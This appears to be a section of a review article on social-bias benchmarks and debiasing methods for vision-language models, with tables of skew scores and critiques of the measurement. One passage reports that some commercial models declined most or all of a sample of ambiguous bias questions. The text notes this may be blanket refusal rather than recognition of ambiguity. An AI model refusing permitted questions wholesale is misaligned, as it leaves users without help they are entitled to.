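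### From one set of labels to another

The labels in CMSC, the synthetic dataset by Cheng and colleagues, fall into three categories: personality, responsibility and education. The researchers fine-tuned each of their four models on one category at a time, then tested it on FairFace's real photographs with occupation labels. The table gives MinSkew after plain fine-tuning. MinSkew is the score of the most disadvantaged group, and a score of zero is fair.

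| Model | Before tuning | Personality only | Responsibility only | Education only | All 18 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 | −1.19 | −1.98 | −1.42 | −1.02 |
| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 | −3.32 | −1.39 | −3.43 | −1.31 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | −1.63 | −3.16 | −3.47 | −1.68 | −1.39 |
| Bunny-8B | −1.14 | −1.13 | −1.13 | −1.22 | −1.00 |

Of the 12 runs that each used a single group of labels, four made the model clearly fairer, three changed little and five made it worse. Personality labels helped LLaVA-7B most, while only responsibility labels helped LLaVA-13B much. Qwen-VL improved only with the full set of labels.

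A study that reported only MaxSkew, the score of the most favoured group, would have missed the damage to Qwen-VL, because that score improved from 0.85 to 0.70 after training on personality and to 0.66 after training on responsibility. The researchers' own method, counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD), didn't prevent the damage. Qwen-VL's MinSkew was still −3.10 after CSD training on personality and −3.01 after CSD training on responsibility.

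Transfer within CMSC was just as uneven. Personality training cut Qwen-VL's MaxSkew for responsibility from 2.27 to 0.35 but left education almost unchanged (2.41 to 2.35). In LLaVA-7B, the same training lowered education from 3.98 to 3.18 and left responsibility at 2.20.

Training on CMSC, which has broader labels, helped more on the occupation dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, than training on SocialCounterfactuals helped on CMSC. Training on CMSC improved LLaVA-7B's MinSkew on SocialCounterfactuals from −2.06 to −0.47. Training on SocialCounterfactuals moved LLaVA-7B's MinSkew on CMSC only from −1.62 to −1.60 and made LLaVA-13B's slightly worse, although it did reduce LLaVA-7B's MaxSkew from 1.48 to 0.81.

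Some of these gains may have little to do with social bias. Cheng and colleagues used a training-free anti-hallucination method as a baseline, and it improved LLaVA-13B's MinSkew on FairFace from −3.36 to −0.95. Plain fine-tuning on CMSC reached only −1.31. The baseline also outperformed plain fine-tuning on Qwen-VL, but not on the other two models.

One possible reason is that MinSkew is very sensitive to labels that a model rarely uses. If a model gives a label to ten people drawn from seven equally common races, at least one race will be missing about nine times in ten, even if the label is unrelated to race. Spreading the model's answers more evenly over the labels would therefore improve MinSkew even if it weakened no stereotype.

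### Scores above the ceiling

LLaVA-7B's average MaxSkew of 3.98 on education is about twice 1.95, the maximum possible for seven equally common races. A score of 3.98 would require the favoured race to make up about 766% of the people who got a label. A single misprint can't explain the problem, because before tuning, LLaVA-7B and Qwen-VL both exceeded the maximum on all three groups of labels, while LLaVA-13B and Bunny stayed below it.

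The obvious mistakes don't explain the figure of 3.98. Using base-2 logarithms would raise the maximum possible value only to 2.81, and adding up the Skews for gender, race and age would raise it only to 3.33. Very uneven test images could produce 3.98, but Cheng and colleagues describe theirs as balanced.

In LLaVA-13B and Qwen-VL, as in LLaVA-7B, the overall MaxSkew on CMSC is lower than all three group scores. That could be harmless if the overall test offered all 18 labels at once, since a longer list changes the answers, but it wouldn't raise the maximum possible MaxSkew.

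The computed score is therefore probably not the Skew the formula defines. Readers can't convert it into shares of people or compare it with Skew in other studies.

The FairFace scores are more believable because every MaxSkew is below 1. But the MaxSkew formula divides by a group's share of the people who truly have a given label, and FairFace has no occupation labels. The natural substitute is the group's share of the whole dataset, though Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they used it.

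### Prompts, pictures and labels

Cheng and colleagues report results only for prompts that tell the model to judge people by race, gender and age. Training may have weakened the stereotypes, or it may have taught the models to ignore that instruction, which ordinary users would rarely write.

In a small user study, participants saw pictures with answers from the original LLaVA and from the CSD version, and 85% of their votes went to CSD. This doesn't settle whether the reduction holds outside the test it was trained on. One sample question was whether a person was a tool user or a weapon user, which depends on recognising the object in the person's hand.

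A model may also respond to traces that the image generator leaves in synthetic pictures. Cheng and colleagues compared 1,000 pictures from each dataset with 1,000 real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which is zero when two collections have the same image statistics. CMSC scored 24.35 and SocialCounterfactuals 27.17. CMSC's pictures are slightly closer to the real ones by this measure, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining differences vary with race or gender. The researchers acknowledge that their generator may associate boxing gloves with belligerence, but their study doesn't examine such associations.

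The labels are crude as well. In a synthetic picture, the person's race is a word in the prompt, so a "Latino" face is whatever the generator draws for that word. The results also don't show how the models treat people who don't fit the datasets' gender and race categories.

Real photographs avoid the need for an image generator, but their surroundings can indicate the person's gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of real photographs. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. The researchers then altered the pictures without changing the people and measured how much the gap in "yes" answers between pictures of men and pictures of women changed.

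Blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's measured bias by 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one collection. Changing the lighting, which is less closely linked to gender, mostly changed the scores by less than 10%.

These are relative changes, so a gap that grows from 1 point to 2.7 points counts as a 170% increase. Even so, a debiasing method that lowers a bias score on ordinary photographs by a fifth may have changed only how the model responds to kitchens and sports equipment. This problem affects the audit by Girrbach and colleagues less because they cropped their pictures to the person.

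### From multiple choice to free text

In the test by Lin and colleagues, CSD's gains on labels didn't carry over to Janus-Pro-7B's written descriptions. Counterfactual ensemble decoding, which doesn't change the weights, reduced gender bias in both choices between occupations and free descriptions.

Even without debiasing, bias in one format poorly predicts bias in another. Xiang and colleagues measured the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, both in free captions and when the model had to choose between "his" and "her".

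| Model | Captions | Pronouns, one person | Pronouns, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | −0.1 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −27.5 | −45.4 |

The pronoun test shows large biases in opposite directions in the two models, although both look fair when judged by their captions. A model can write "person" in a caption, which counts as correct, so captions can hide a bias that appears when the model has to choose a pronoun.

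Xiang and colleagues report that three of six models reversed the direction of their bias between two caption datasets. That finding is weak because the smaller dataset has only 119 pictures of each gender. On that dataset, the bias of each of the three models was only 0.84 points from zero, a difference of one picture.

Other tests suggest that free text leaves more room for stereotypes. Hirota and colleagues gave 20 models a photo of a face, presented as the user's own, along with tasks unrelated to the photo. The average bias score was 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations of technical terms and 1.5 for exam questions.

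The size of this difference is uncertain because rare occupations can inflate the story score, a problem the exam questions don't have. The story score averages over every occupation and trait that appears, apparently with equal weight. An occupation that appears in only four stories would score 37.5 on average for gender, even if the model ignored the user's photo.

The researchers tried one remedy in the story task, an instruction not to judge people by physical characteristics. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gender score only from 27.3 to 25.2.

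*Bias in the Picture* (2025) tested multimodal models on open-ended questions about news photographs, using 1,343 image-question pairs and a language model as judge. Models whose answers were more faithful to the picture weren't necessarily less biased. Stereotypes about gender and occupation were especially common.

### From text to pictures

A model may also avoid a stereotype when answering from text but rely on it when answering from a picture. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) adapts BBQ, a set of text questions about social bias, to pictures. In one scenario, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown". The researchers generated pictures for 12,640 such scenarios and replaced the names in the answer options with "left" and "right".

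All 23 open models chose "unknown" less often with pictures. The average drop was 29 percentage points, but it varied widely.

| Model | "Unknown" with text | "Unknown" with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95% | 85% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 91% | 38% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96% | 54% |

In a separate check, all seven models tested could tell which person had the relevant attribute at least 90% of the time, so poor image recognition doesn't explain the bias. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 93% of the time but still almost never answered "unknown". When models did pick someone in a picture, they picked the stereotypical person about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

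Some of the drop may come from the test itself. The picture version leaves out the story, and adding a neutral description of the scene recovered about 5 points on average. BBQ's text questions have also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them in training. But the gap is too large, and varies too much between models, for a developer to assume that a text-only test covers pictures.

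### When "can't tell" is the right answer

A model that answered "unknown" to every question in *Melange* would get a perfect score. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no questions with a clear answer, which would expose this.

*SB-Bench* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) uses real images for its ambiguous questions, partly because earlier datasets relied on synthetic ones. DebiasLens, which switches off "social neurons", raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy on this benchmark's age questions by about five points.

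That gain is smaller than the effect of changing how the answers are marked. An and colleagues first matched answers to the options with fixed rules, then with another language model, Phi-4. This switch alone raised the unmodified model's measured accuracy on age from 43.1% to 50.4%. With Phi-4 marking, DebiasLens raised it further to 53.8%. The improvement appears under both methods, but it could arise because DebiasLens makes the image features vaguer, which lowers the model's confidence about what an image shows.

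The same ambiguity is more extreme in commercial models. Hirota and colleagues found that GPT-5 "refused" 83% of a sample of SB-Bench questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 100%. They counted "unsure" as a refusal because it gives them no difference between groups to measure, but "unsure" can be the correct answer on SB-Bench. Claude's result could mean either that it recognises every trick question or that it declines any question about a person.

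Only questions with clear answers can distinguish between these explanations. BBQ includes such questions by pairing each ambiguous text with a version that supplies the missing fact. A model that has merely become reluctant to answer will say "unknown" to both versions, while one that still stereotypes will make more mistakes when the fact contradicts the stereotype.

Tests that included clear cases showed that some methods overcorrect. At full strength, the steering method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-7B much less accurate on pictures with one right answer. Overcorrection can also make a model misidentify people. Example pictures of women led MiniCPM-o 2.6 to misidentify people, mostly men.

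### Newer and commercial models

The evidence on transfer between groups of labels comes from four open 2023–24 models. *Melange* covers models as recent as Qwen3.6 but tested none of them after debiasing.

The best evidence on commercial models comes from the study by Hirota and colleagues, which included Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-5. All four are older than the companies' current models. Averaged over gender and race, the commercial models scored 19.0 on stories, compared with 29.3 for the open models.

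The two sets of models scored almost the same on explanations of technical terms, at 4.5 and 4.7. GPT-5's gender score of 3.6 on this task means one gender got the more technical explanation about 52% of the time. With one or two thousand comparisons per subject, chance alone would produce a score of about 2, so any real difference is small.

It is unclear why the commercial models had lower story scores. Safety training alone doesn't explain them, because Google's open Gemma 3 also had such training, and its 12-billion-parameter version scored 42.7 for gender, among the highest. Hirota and colleagues suggest the reason may be that companies keep monitoring and correcting their models after release. They couldn't test this because most developers disclose too little about their training data and methods.
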